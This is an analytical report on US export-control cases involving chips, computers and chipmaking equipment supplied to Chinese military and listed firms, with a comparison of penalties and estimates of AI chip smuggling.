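Shih was born in Taiwan, became a US citizen in 1989 and spent much of his career designing microwave chips for American defence contractors. He also taught at the University of California, Los Angeles. From about 2011 he was president of Chengdu GaStone, a Chinese company that was building a chip factory.

Shih first tried to get the technology legally. In March 2012 he signed a statement for BIS supporting a Californian company's application to license manufacturing technology to GaStone for $12 million. BIS returned the application and asked for more detail, but the company never resubmitted it, according to an affidavit by FBI agent Alexander Storino (2018) in *Criminal Complaint*. On 9 November 2012 the company told Shih that the deal would probably not happen. Five days later he asked a former colleague to find out more about another American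 manufacturer, whose process he called "the best so far".

That manufacturer was Cree, which made chips to customers' designs. Shih wanted monolithic microwave integrated circuits (MMICs), which amplify microwave signals and are used in radar, electronic warfare and missile guidance, and in commercial equipment. Shih's customer was AVIC 607, a Chinese state-owned company that develops weapons, and engineers at the firm Chengdu RML worked with Shih on the designs, according to the appeal ruling by Judge Hurwitz (2023), *United States v. Shih*.

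Shih approached Cree through Kiet Mai, an engineer who had once worked under him and now ran a small consultancy, MicroEx. Cree sent Mai an export questionnaire in February 2013. Mai forwarded it to Shih, writing "I don't want to make any mistakes". Shih filled it in, naming MicroEx as the customer, answering that the chips would not be subject to export controls, and writing "n/a" in the space about shipping abroad. Mai then signed the form.

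Cree's staff had been suspicious at first, Storino wrote, because MicroEx used a Gmail address and had no credit history and little online presence. But they accepted Mai's assurance that the chips were for domestic use. Cree then gave him a login to its design portal, which he passed to Shih, who shared it with the engineers in Chengdu. The engineers designed the chips with Cree's software and ran simulations to test them. On 26 December 2013 Cree shipped four wafers, thin discs that each hold many chips, to MicroEx. Shih sent them to China through intermediaries early the next year.

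Part of the money came through Pullman Lane, a company of Shih's whose registered business was film and play production. Pullman Lane received $1 million from Qing'an International Trading, a company in Beijing, in June 2010.

### The evidence against Shih

US officials were looking at GaStone by March 2014, when the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote a report on it from public sources. Storino's affidavit, written almost four years later, drew on bank and visa records, interviews with Cree's staff, and e-mails that agents had obtained with search warrants. Canadian police also helped, because one of the companies that moved money for the scheme had its account in Canada.

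Shih's career made it easier to prove that he knew the chips needed a licence. A former employer had trained him in export compliance, and in January 2010 an associate had e-mailed him the Entity List and a set of official questions and answers about exports to China. He also signed a BIS form for GaStone in 2012, which made it hard for him to claim a year later that he was unfamiliar with licensing. The false questionnaire was stronger evidence, because he had little reason to hide the customer and the destination from Cree if he thought the export was lawful.

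Shih's lawyers argued that the chips came from fundamental research, which the regulations exempt. Hurwitz answered that the exemption covers publicly available technology, meaning information, and that jurors could reasonably treat the chips as goods, especially as Shih's business plans were aimed at a specific customer. The defence also produced two boxes of Cree chips that a paralegal said had been in Shih's house all along, and argued that these chips had never gone to China. The jury convicted Shih on all 18 counts in mid-2019.

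The prosecution made the evidence on missiles sound firmer than it was. Its expert on Chinese companies, Peter Mattis, testified that AVIC 607 seemed to focus on components that "might" go into missiles or their guidance systems. In closing, the prosecutor told jurors they had heard that the company develops both missiles and guidance systems. Hurwitz found that the record supported the prosecutor's statement, citing Shih's documents and other experts who had described military uses for the chips.

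### The Ninth Circuit on "rated for operation"

In April 2020 the trial judge, John Kronstadt, overturned the verdict on the main export count. The rule required a licence for MMICs "rated for operation" above certain frequencies and power levels. Because the regulations elsewhere said "designed or rated", Kronstadt reasoned that "rated" must mean more than "designed". He took it to mean that someone had tested the finished chip and confirmed its performance, which nobody had done with these chips before they left the country.

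The government appealed, and in July 2023 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, restored the verdict. Judge Hurwitz relied on dictionaries that define a device's rating as what it is designed to do, and accepted that this made the phrase "designed or rated" partly redundant. Kronstadt's reading would have let an exporter design a controlled chip, simulate it reliably, ship it freely and test it abroad. Shih's chips were handled in much the same way, and tests in China matched the simulations.

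The ruling lengthened Shih's sentence. Kronstadt had originally sentenced him to 63 months, fined him $300,000 and ordered him to repay $362,698 to the tax authorities, according to the Justice Department's *Electrical Engineer Sentenced to More Than Five Years in Prison*. With the export count restored, the recommended range rose from 46–57 months to 97–120, and Kronstadt imposed 85. Shih appealed again, arguing that the controls on his chips implemented an international agreement and so served foreign policy, which would have meant a lower range. The court upheld the sentence in October 2024. Hurwitz (2024) noted in *USA v. Shih* that the regulations listed national security as one of the reasons for the controls.

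Mai had pleaded guilty to smuggling in 2018 and testified at the trial. He received 18 months' probation and a $5,000 fine.

### The firms in China

Wu lived in Shenzhen but visited the Massachusetts office once a year, which probably made him easier to arrest. Prosecutors indicted his Chinese company for the same crimes. Through a Boston lawyer, the company asked Judge Saris to dismiss the charges (*U.S. v. Chitron Electronics Co. Ltd*, 2009). It then refused to appear for trial, and the court fined it $1.9 million for contempt. The American subsidiary, which the jury had convicted alongside Wu and Wei, received a $15.5 million fine, according to ICE's *Massachusetts resident sentenced to 36 months in prison* (2011).

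BIS barred the American company from exports until January 2021 and extended the order to the Shenzhen and Hong Kong companies so they could not take over its business. The Justice Department did not name any of Chitron's military customers as defendants.

The main measure against the Chinese firms in Shih's case was the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added GaStone and Qing'an in August 2014, about seven months after Cree shipped the wafers. Chengdu RML, whose engineers had used Cree's portal, stayed off the list until BIS's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), more than five years after the jury convicted Shih. BIS said it listed RML for acquiring or trying to acquire American goods to support China's military modernisation, and for supplying the armed forces with precision-guided missiles and satellite communication systems.

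## American computing in Chinese weapons laboratories

Chitron and Shih exported parts that had few ordinary buyers. Chinese weapons laboratories have also used the kinds of computers and processors that banks, universities and gamers buy, and selling these can be illegal solely because of the customer. Two institutions obtained such hardware despite American rules. The China Academy of Engineering Physics, in Sichuan, develops nuclear weapons, and its physicists worked on the country's first hydrogen bomb. The National University of Defense Technology, in Changsha, builds supercomputers and answers to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

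The Academy was one of the first Chinese institutions on the Entity List. A Federal Register rule of 30 June 1997 named it, its computing centre and its institutes for explosives, fluid physics and nuclear physics. BIS did not list the University until February 2015, although an American server had turned up there in 1997.

### Computer controls in the 1990s

At the time, the US government rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. In January 1996 the Clinton administration relaxed the export limits. Exporters could now sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in China without a licence, but needed one to sell a machine of 2,000 MTOPS or more to a military or weapons-related buyer. For machines between those two figures, the need for a licence depended on the customer, and exporters had to determine for themselves which kind of customer they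 had.

Some industry and government officials told GAO in 1998 that computer companies lacked the information to distinguish civilian from military users in China. Commerce approved 395 licences for high-performance computers worldwide in fiscal year 1995, but only 42 in 1997. From January 1996 to September 1997, American companies sent 77 such computers to China without individual licences.

The administration had relied on a Stanford University study, which argued that machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS would soon be too widespread to control. GAO thought the study had too little evidence for this and found that American firms' subsidiaries dominated sales abroad. The few foreign competitors were subject to their own countries' export controls, so a Chinese weapons laboratory could not simply have bought an equivalent machine elsewhere.

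Congress then required exporters to give Commerce ten days' notice of sales to China above 2,000 MTOPS, and required Commerce to inspect every such computer after delivery. China did not allow inspections until June 1998, and then only under restrictions. In October 1999 GAO counted 286 exported computers that Commerce had not checked, almost two-thirds of them in China. Even when an inspection took place, the inspector could confirm where a computer was but not what it was calculating.

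Penalties in the cases that came to light varied widely. New World Transtechnology, a Texas exporter, pleaded guilty to shipping computers to a Chinese nuclear equipment factory in 1992 and falsely declaring that they needed no licence. According to the Department of Commerce, the court fined it $10,000. In 1997 another court fined Digital Creations, a New Jersey company, $800,000 over the unlicensed export of a computer to China. An IBM subsidiary received the maximum fine of $8.5 million in 1998, after 17 computers went to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

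### A server for "city electricity"

The machine that reached Changsha was a server made by Sun Microsystems, a Californian company. It was rated at about 2,700 MTOPS, so only a military buyer needed a licence for it. Sun sold it through Automated Systems, a Hong Kong reseller that could also buy it without a licence. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Is China Diverting High Technology to US Foes?*, a Commerce official said the reseller had sold it on to a scientific institute near Beijing. In June 1997 the government determined that the server was at a military institute in Changsha. Sun got it back that November, after Commerce passed on what the embassy in Beijing had learned about the institute.

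The Bureau of Export Administration (2002), as BIS was then called, alleged in a charging letter that a Sun subsidiary in Hong Kong had helped hide the buyer. It said the subsidiary had caused investigators to receive a false statement that the user was "China Scientific Inst." and the purpose was "city electricity". The real recipient was the National University of Defense Technology, which the settlement papers also call the Changsha Institute of Science and Technology.

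Officials dated the letter 31 January 2002, a week before the usual time limit of five years from the export. Sun and two subsidiaries paid $291,000 in December 2003, and the reseller paid $22,000, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Sun Microsystems, Inc. Settles Charges over Unlicensed Exports* (2003). Most of the $291,000 was for other matters, including two servers for the Egyptian army and breaches of licence conditions. For the Changsha server, each subsidiary paid $11,000, the legal maximum for one violation. In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Sun Microsystems Fined $291,000 in Crackdown*, Sun emphasised that it had settled "without admitting or denying the allegations".

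The subsidiaries also had to stop dealing with the institute for one year unless BIS consented. BIS knew by then the institute's alias and that it was a military university, but did not add it to the Entity List for another eleven years.

### The Academy's tenders and research papers

For their Wall Street Journal article *China’s Top Nuclear-Weapons Lab Used American Computer Chips Decades After Ban*, Lin and Strumpf (2023) reviewed the Academy's procurement records to see what it had bought and its published research to see what its scientists had used.

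The records showed at least a dozen purchases of American chips in two and a half years. Resellers in China, mostly small companies, sold the chips, some of them inside complete computing systems. Many went to a laboratory for computational fluid dynamics, a field that includes the modelling of nuclear explosions. The chips included Intel's Xeon Gold processors and Nvidia's GeForce RTX graphics cards, versions of which anyone could order on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. One tender, from November 2020, was for systems with 60 Intel processors and 49 Nvidia chips, including four V100s, which are made for data centres.

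The quantities are small, and none of the chips was from the latest generation. But published tenders probably do not cover everything the Academy buys, so the dozen purchases are a minimum.

Lin and Strumpf also found 34 papers from the previous decade in which Academy researchers mentioned using American chips. Nuclear experts judged that at least seven described work that could help maintain a nuclear stockpile. Six of these were about inertial confinement fusion, in which powerful lasers set off small-scale reactions like those in a thermonuclear weapon. Countries that no longer test their weapons use such experiments to refine the computer codes that replace tests. But the field is also used in civilian energy research, and the papers do not establish that any particular chip improved a warhead.

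In one of the six papers, the researchers used an Intel Core i7 processor and a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti, a gaming card from 2017. That card performs about 11 trillion operations per second, roughly a thousand times the speed of the fastest computer a civilian buyer in China could get without a licence in 1996.

An ordinary Chinese customer could have bought the V100 without a licence even under the later AI chip rules. It does 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a total processing performance of 2,000, and its large die keeps its performance density below the thresholds. Only the Academy's place on the Entity List restricted the sale. The listing may not have covered every chip, because many American designs are manufactured abroad, which can put them outside US rules. The purchases defeated the purpose of the listing, but a prosecutor would have had to show for each one that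 US law covered the chip and that the seller knew it.

Lin and Strumpf reported no penalty for any of the purchases. The latest measure against the Academy that they mentioned came in June 2020, when Commerce added ten of the Academy's affiliates and 17 of its aliases to the list. BIS told them that "full visibility on ultimate end users is a large undertaking" for mass-market products. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded to their report the same day in *McCaul on Reports China's Top Nuclear Weapons Lab Used Restricted American Tech* (2023), pointing to his committee's oversight of BIS.

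The Academy had also asked for bids to service circuit boards designed by Cadence Design Systems of San Jose, California. Cadence told the Journal that it followed all US export rules, including those covering companies on the Entity List. Two and a half years later, it admitted that it had violated those rules in its dealings with another customer.

### Cadence and the Central South CAD Center

Cadence makes electronic design automation tools, the software and hardware engineers use to design chips and simulate them before manufacture. On 28 July 2025 it agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls between February 2015 and April 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*. The real customer for the exports was the National University of Defense Technology.

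BIS had listed the University for using American processors to build the Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 supercomputers, which it believed were used for nuclear weapons work. In 2017, researchers at an institute affiliated with the Academy wrote about the importance of Intel's chips to Tianhe-2.

Cadence's records listed the customer as the "Central South CAD Center", which had been buying from Cadence's Shanghai subsidiary since 2002. The address on file, 54 Beiya Road, Changsha, does not exist, but there is a 54 Deya Road on the University's campus. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* lists 56 illegal transactions with the Center between 2015 and 2020, worth $45.3 million. About $32 million of that was hardware, sold or lent, and the rest was software and ready-made chip designs. The Justice Department counted at least 59 exports.

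Cadence's export control officer told staff about the University's listing on the day it took effect, and warned that sales to it would need licences. Three months later the head of sales in China asked colleagues to call the customer by the Center's initials in English and to use the University's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". In March 2016 an employee in China prepared a sales presentation explaining that the listing was about supercomputers thought to simulate nuclear explosions. Technicians worked on the campus, which one described as a "military based campus". In October 2019 an employee had a colleague recall a weekly e-mail about customers and resend it without a reference to the People's Liberation Army.

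Cadence admitted that staff in China, who earned commission on their sales, hid the University's involvement from its compliance department. But executives elsewhere had reason to ask questions. In August 2016 the vice president for the Asia-Pacific region told a more senior colleague that the Center had built the Tianhe supercomputer. The subsidiary later sold the Center more than $43 million worth of goods. BIS did not allege that this executive knew the Center was the University, but looking up who built Tianhe would have shown that it was.

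In April 2020, Cadence's finance department noticed that it could find no information about the Center. A credit manager reported that there was "literally nothing about them in English", and that a colleague had found nothing in Chinese either. Cadence treated this as a question of whether the Center would pay. A finance vice president suggested relying on the customer's payment history, and a further $15.6 million in exports followed.

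### The transfer to Phytium, and the penalty

Cadence's American lawyers noticed the link in September 2020, when a change in the rules on military users led them to examine customers more closely. They stopped sales to the Center. The company then agreed to move the Center's contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer that supplied processors for the Tianhe machines and shared staff with the Center. The deputy general counsel who handled the transfer wrote of the two customers, "we also know they are related". Cadence gave Phytium software and designs until February 2021 and stopped doing business with it in March, before transferring any hardware. BIS added Phytium to the Entity List in April.

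This episode is harder to excuse than the sales in Shanghai because the company's lawyers had already found the problem. The regulations forbid passing on goods that the sender has reason to know were exported illegally.

| Part of the Cadence settlement | Amount |
|---|---|
| Criminal penalties, including about $45 million in forfeiture | Nearly $118 million |
| Civil penalty to BIS | $95.3 million |
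| Total after each agency credited payments to the other | More than $140.6 million |

The total is about three times the value of the exports BIS counted, and about 3 per cent of Cadence's revenue in 2024. Prosecutors took 20 per cent off the maximum criminal fine because Cadence had partly cooperated. It had not reported the violations itself, and it had not done enough to hand over relevant messages or arrange interviews with some employees in China. Cadence also expected three years' probation, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Cadence to plead guilty and pay US$140mil to US for China sales* (2025).

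The plea agreement needed a judge's approval, and that September the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025), still described the company as having "agreed to plead guilty". Prosecutors charged only the company, and neither agency announced charges against any employee. The missing interviews may partly explain this, since most of the people who hid the University's name worked in China.

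### Why chips from a distributor are harder to trace

Investigators could reconstruct the Cadence case because the company's engineers installed the hardware on campus and came back to repair it, and each visit produced e-mails and work orders. Three other companies on the Entity List downloaded Cadence software after they were listed, but could not use most of it because Cadence withheld the licence keys. The licences for the machine tools in Nanchang had also kept the seller involved after delivery.

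A processor bought from a Chinese reseller works without on-site help from Intel or an activation key from Nvidia. If an ordinary customer needs no licence for it, officials usually have no declared final user to check. The distributor's sale to a shop and the shop's sale to a systems builder can both be legal. The last seller may be the only one who knows that the computer is for a weapons laboratory, and that seller is probably a small company in China with no American office to search.

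Sellers' records were already poor in the 1990s, when the goods were whole computers. GAO found that some exporters had reported their resellers as the final users, and one company had given the purpose of several machines as "resale". The Stanford study listed traits that make computers hard to control, including small size, large numbers, sales through resellers and low prices. It suggested that tracking could become difficult at between 200 and several thousand units. GAO was right that the study had not proved its case for the computers of 1996, but that description fits a modern graphics card much better. Buyers can also link many modest processors into a more powerful system after delivery, so the size of an order is a poor guide to the power of the finished computer.

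Nvidia told Lin and Strumpf that the chips in the Academy's research were common in personal computers, and that no company could monitor where millions of PCs end up. This is reasonable for gaming cards but less so for the V100s in the 2020 tender, which sell in smaller numbers to professional buyers. Ian Stewart, who directs the Washington office of a non-proliferation research centre, argued that distributors should not be allowed to sell such technology to unknown users.

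The most powerful AI chips are easier to police than gaming cards in one respect, because exporting them to any buyer in China requires a licence, so a prosecutor does not have to prove that the buyer was a weapons laboratory. But they still pass through distributors and server makers, and a reseller can move them to a new address without telling Nvidia.

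## Companies that supplied Huawei and SMIC

Seagate and Applied Materials knew who their customers were, unlike makers of mass-market processors, which may never learn who uses their chips. Seagate, an American maker of hard drives, sold to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company that BIS put on the Entity List in May 2019. Applied Materials, a leading American maker of chipmaking equipment, sold to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which BIS added to the list in December 2020. Each company treated goods it shipped from Asia as outside US rules. BIS disagreed and fined Seagate $300 million in 2023 and Applied Materials $252.5 million in 2026.

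TSMC made chips for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and the same chips were found inside a Huawei AI processor. As of late November 2026, BIS had not penalised TSMC or announced any charge or settlement.

### Seagate's hard drives

Huawei's listing in 2019 covered everything already subject to US rules, but not many goods made in foreign factories. On 17 August 2020 BIS introduced a version of the foreign direct product rule written for Huawei. As BIS (2023) explained when it announced the Seagate settlement, a foreign-made item now needed a licence if the seller knew that a listed Huawei company was a party to the transaction and the factory, or a major component of it, was a direct product of certain American technology or software. A hard drive made in Asia with no American parts could therefore come under US law because of one essential machine on the production line.

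Only three companies could make hard drives. Two promptly and publicly stopped supplying Huawei, but Seagate announced in September 2020 that it would continue, which made it Huawei's only source. It signed a three-year cooperation agreement and, between January and September 2021, approved lines of credit for Huawei totalling more than $1 billion. BIS counted 429 violations up to 29 September 2021, covering 7,420,496 drives worth about $1.1 billion, or roughly $149 each.

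Seagate interpreted the rule as not covering its drives, and told investors so in October 2022, after BIS had sent it a proposed list of charges. When the company settled, its chief executive, Dave Mosley, still said "we believed we complied", in a statement carried by TechYes. No judge considered Seagate's interpretation, because the company admitted the conduct BIS described. But Seagate had seen both its rivals give up a large customer in response to the same rule, which was a good reason to ask BIS before taking over their share of the business.

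The sales were never secret. In October 2021, Republican staff of the Senate Commerce Committee published a report that concluded Seagate had probably broken the rule and criticised the lack of enforcement. BIS has not said what prompted its investigation.

The settlement came about 19 months after the last shipment BIS counted. Seagate agreed to pay $15 million a quarter over five years and to undergo audits. BIS imposed a five-year denial order but suspended it. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2023) described the case as one of the first major actions under the foreign direct product rule.

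### Applied Materials and the route through South Korea

Ion implanters fire charged atoms into silicon wafers to change how the silicon conducts electricity. Applied Materials built the main modules of its implanters in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and until September 2020 it shipped them straight to SMIC without needing a licence. Its trade compliance staff had begun preparing for that to change in the spring of 2020, when they discussed a "dual-build" process in which workers would start the modules in Gloucester and finish them in South Korea, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026).

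On 25 September 2020 BIS told Applied by letter that it needed a licence to send SMIC this type of equipment. The next day a managing director told employees to go into "hyper drive" on South Korea. Applied requested licences to ship directly from Massachusetts, but it feared SMIC would turn to foreign competitors while BIS considered the applications. In March 2021 it sent the first equipment through its Korean subsidiary.

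BIS counted 54 completed re-exports and two attempts between November 2020 and July 2022. The equipment was worth $126,250,150, an average of about $2.25 million per violation.

The legal theory was simpler than in Seagate's case because it did not rely on the foreign direct product rule. BIS argued that the equipment shipped from Gloucester was still American when it left South Korea, so sending it to SMIC was an unlicensed re-export of US goods.

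Applied's compliance staff had concluded that work done in South Korea could "substantially transform" the equipment into a foreign product. A foreign product is generally free of US controls if no more than 25 per cent of it is controlled American content, though some goods and destinations have stricter limits. The staff drew up a checklist that gave heavy weight to hours of labour. The company's computer system blocked shipments to SMIC, and employees overrode the block when a shipment passed the checklist.

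Substantial transformation is a test from customs law, and the phrase does not appear in the export regulations. The facts weighed against Applied even under the ordinary meaning of "foreign-made". Work on every order began in Massachusetts, and nearly all the parts needed to finish it also came from there. One type of module was stored in South Korea without being modified.

BIS accepted that Applied had misunderstood the rules, but this was no defence under strict liability. BIS wrote in the order that further assembly abroad does not make an item foreign when it involves "little or no" foreign parts, but gave no figure for how many would be enough. The law firm ArentFox Schiff thought the case raised significant questions for companies that use American components in goods they assemble abroad.

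In 2023, Reuters made public a criminal investigation into the Korean shipments (Freifeld and Ward, 2026, *Applied Materials to pay $252 million over illegal exports to China*). No prosecution followed, and Applied said that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had closed their inquiries without action, according to TrendForce. The Justice Department has not given its reasons, but wilfulness would have been hard to prove if Applied had sincerely misread the rules.

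Applied Materials settled on 11 February 2026, three and a half years after the last violation. It admitted the conduct, agreed to two audits of its China business and accepted a three-year suspended denial order.

### TSMC's dies in a Huawei processor

TSMC manufactures chips that other companies design. In 2025 it made 12,682 different products for 534 customers, according to TSMC's annual report. It often delivers the chips as dies, the small pieces of silicon cut from a wafer, which another company then packages into a finished processor.

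In October 2024 the news site The Information reported that the Commerce Department was investigating whether TSMC had made chips for Huawei. TSMC replied that it was a law-abiding company with a robust system for monitoring exports, Taipei Times (2024) reported. TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor and found a TSMC die, according to Claims Journal (2025). TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo. In October 2024 it also told the American and Taiwanese authorities that a customer's chip might have reached a restricted company, and TSMC says it has cooperated with them since.

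Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. Two unnamed people told Reuters that Sophgo's design matched the chip in the 910B, according to the South China Morning Post. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. In August 2026, the House Select Committee on China called Sophgo a front company through which Huawei obtained "millions" of dies in 2023 and 2024. Neither TSMC nor BIS has published a count of the dies or their value.

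BIS has published no charges, so outsiders can only infer its legal theory. TSMC's factories are in Taiwan, so any case would probably depend on the foreign direct product rule. Under the Huawei version of that rule, BIS would have to show that TSMC knew a listed Huawei company was involved, because without that knowledge the sale needs no licence. This is an exception to the usual strict liability. The export regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, which BIS can infer from a company's deliberate avoidance of the facts. TSMC might still be able to claim ignorance because its declared customer was Sophgo, a defence Seagate could not have used because its declared customer was Huawei.

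BIS might avoid that difficulty by relying on the general AI chip rules. If the die exceeded the performance thresholds, TSMC needed a licence to send it to any designer in China, and Huawei's role would not matter. The dispute would then be about the die's performance and when TSMC shipped it, because the thresholds changed in late 2023.

TSMC wrote in an annual report that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses its chips, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips* (2025). That is true of a foundry with hundreds of customers, but it is a less persuasive explanation for an order of millions of large AI dies from one little-known Chinese company, when Huawei was the obvious Chinese buyer for such chips and could not legally order them.

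American officials first responded with restrictions on future sales. In November 2024 Commerce ordered TSMC to stop sending Chinese customers AI chips made with its 7-nanometre process or anything more advanced (GZERO Media, 2024). A rule of January 2025 required foundries to presume that an advanced chip was a restricted AI chip unless an approved designer or packaging firm vouched for it. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the diversion to Huawei had exposed foundries as a weak point in the controls. In November 2026 BIS told foundries to stop relying on customers' performance figures, and TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers (Morales, 2026).

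The claim that TSMC could be fined comes from one Reuters report of April 2025, which cited two unnamed people as saying the company could pay $1 billion or more to settle. Cao (2025) noted in *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* that it was unclear how or when the matter might end. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*, BIS usually begins such a case with a proposed charging letter, which lists the violations and their value and gives the company 30 days to respond. Nobody has announced such a letter for TSMC.

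Jeffrey Kessler called the reports about TSMC "a huge concern" at the February 2025 hearing on his nomination to run BIS. He did not include TSMC among the landmark cases he listed for Congress 17 months later. BIS has five years to act on a shipment, so it has until 2028 to act on dies shipped in 2023.

### How BIS sets a civil penalty

For shipments as large as these, the legal maximum is twice the value of the transaction.

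Within that limit, BIS follows published guidelines. Officials first decide whether the case is "egregious" and whether the company reported itself before they found out. In an egregious case, the starting penalty can be as high as the legal maximum, or half of that if the company reported itself. Other cases start lower. Officials then adjust the penalty for factors such as recklessness, what managers knew, the harm done, the quality of the compliance programme and cooperation with investigators. They can also reduce it if BIS would probably have granted a licence. Most companies settle, so the final penalty is partly negotiated.

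Seagate's revenue figure below is for the fiscal year that covers most of its violations, Applied Materials' is for the year to October 2022, and TSMC's is for calendar 2025.

| | Seagate | Applied Materials | TSMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods | 7.42 million hard drives | Equipment for 56 ion implanters | Reportedly millions of dies |
| Value | $1,104.7 million | $126.3 million | Not published |
| Maximum penalty | $2,209.5 million | $252.5 million | Unknown |
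| Penalty | $300 million | $252.5 million | None |
| Penalty as share of value | 27% | 200% | – |
| Penalty as share of maximum | 14% | 100% | – |
| Annual revenue | $10.7 billion | $25.8 billion | $122.4 billion |
| Penalty as share of revenue | 2.8% | 1.0% | – |

If the rumoured $1 billion penalty for TSMC were correct, the shipments would have been worth at least $500 million, because the penalty can be at most twice their value. The penalty would equal about 0.8 per cent of TSMC's revenue in 2025.

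Applied paid more than seven times as much as Seagate for each dollar of goods. Its penalty would have been about $34 million at Seagate's rate, while Seagate would have owed $2.2 billion at Applied's, a fifth of Seagate's annual revenue. The likelier explanations for the gap are that the rule was new when Seagate broke it, that officials hesitated to demand so large a sum, and that BIS has since become harsher. The companies' conduct does not explain it, since Seagate's sales were nearly nine times as large and it expanded them after its competitors had stopped, whereas Applied had licence applications pending.

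The penalties in smaller settlements don't follow a clear scale either. The German engineering company Exyte reported its own violations, which involved low-sensitivity goods that distributors had passed to SMIC. It still paid $1.5 million on transactions of about $2.8 million, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, or 54 per cent of their value. Seagate paid half that rate, which might make other companies less willing to report themselves. Bosch, another German firm, agreed in June 2026 to pay $36 million over foreign-made goods for Huawei. BIS (2026) valued the tiny electromechanical devices among them at $72.4 million, so the penalty was at most half the value of the goods.

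### Deterrent or cost of business

Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress that before the Trump administration too many businesses saw export controls as "a cost of doing business". He argued that larger penalties had changed this. However, he was judging his own agency's work while asking for more money, and the largest of these fines, Seagate's, came from the previous administration.

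A manager deciding whether to make an illegal sale should compare the likely fine with the profit on that sale, not with the company's annual revenue. Even a fine of 1 per cent of revenue may exceed that profit. BIS put Seagate's penalty at more than twice its estimated net profit from the illegal exports, so the estimated profit was under $150 million. If the fine is twice the profit, a company can still expect to gain from the sale when it thinks the chance of being caught is below one half. Seagate should have thought that chance was high because it had publicly announced its plans, but a fine on this scale would be a much weaker deterrent to a company selling quietly.

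Applied's penalty was harsher by the same measure. The company's overall operating margin was about 30 per cent in 2022. If it earned the same margin on the implanters, the fine was roughly seven times the profit, and the sales would have been profitable on average only if the chance of a penalty was below about one in seven.

That calculation leaves out the other business Applied stood to lose. According to BIS, Applied expected that losing SMIC's implanter orders would cost it $112–150 million a year, and that losing all of SMIC's business would cost more than $1 billion. If the Korean shipments helped Applied keep all of that business, the maximum fine was only about a quarter of one year's benefit. The legal maximum is based on the value of the illegal transactions, not on the legal sales they may protect or on what the goods are worth to the buyer. SMIC had told Applied that implanters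 were the bottleneck in expanding one of its factories, and none were recovered through the fine.

Criminal penalties can exceed the civil limit, as they did for Cadence, but prosecutors have to prove wilfulness. BIS did not announce a penalty for any individual in either the Seagate or the Applied case.

The suspended denial orders could hurt the companies far more than the fines. An active order would stop Applied from exporting anything from its American factories, and about 90 per cent of its revenue came from abroad. Its settlement lets BIS activate the order if Applied fails to pay or to complete its audits on time, but does not list a new violation as a trigger. BIS might also hesitate to stop a major American manufacturer from exporting, and companies presumably know that.

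Evidence of what other firms did is thin and mixed. Seagate's two competitors stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, before BIS had fined anyone under the new rule, so the prospect of enforcement, or simply respect for the law, was enough to stop them. Bosch, however, kept supplying Huawei until September 2024, 17 months after BIS announced the Seagate settlement and called it a "clarion call".

Fines may influence companies that misread the rules more than those that calculate their odds of being caught. A compliance department that knows a wrong checklist can cost $252 million has a strong reason to ask BIS first. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* says that rising fines make good compliance programmes more critical. Companies that want to obey complicated rules also need government training and outreach, which the paper says have slowed.

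David Peters, who heads enforcement at BIS, wants Congress to raise the maximum penalty. Two weeks after the Applied settlement, he testified that current fines were "not enough to punish and deter bad actors" (Peters, 2026, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*). He compared the fixed maximum of about $374,000 per violation, which applies when twice the transaction value is lower, with roughly $1.2 million per transaction under the arms-export law. The difference matters mainly for small sales, since twice the value of an average Applied violation was already about $4.5 million. A higher maximum could have raised Applied's penalty, because BIS had already imposed the most it could. It would not have affected Seagate's, which was $1.9 billion below the existing maximum.

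## How many restricted AI chips have reached China

Smugglers had probably brought several hundred thousand restricted AI chips into China by the end of 2025. Researchers estimate the number from news reports, criminal charges and online advertisements, and their ranges run from about 200,000 to more than a million. The estimates cover finished chips, nearly all of them Nvidia's, and leave out the dies that TSMC made for Sophgo.

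Chip models differ widely in computing power, so researchers convert chip counts into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. An A100 counts as about 0.32, an H20 as 0.15, and a B200, a Blackwell chip, as about 2.5. Like TPP, the unit does not account for memory speed, so it undervalues the H20.

### From a few cards to $100 million orders

Bringing restricted chips into China does not break Chinese law, as ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, noted in an interview about the trade. Sellers can advertise fairly openly, which is why reporters have been able to find them.

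Sellers in 2023 were small, with news reports describing sales of tens of chips at a time. Most were A100s, and some could have entered China legally before October 2022. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, mentions underground markets in Shenzhen and a video of someone who seemed to have obtained four H100s. It suggests that independent entrepreneurs were driving the trade more than state-backed networks.

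Prices were high that year, probably more because chips were scarce than because they were smuggled. Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, found a report of A100s selling for $19,150, or 91 per cent above the usual retail price. Even the A800, which Chinese companies could still import legally, cost 140 per cent more than usual.

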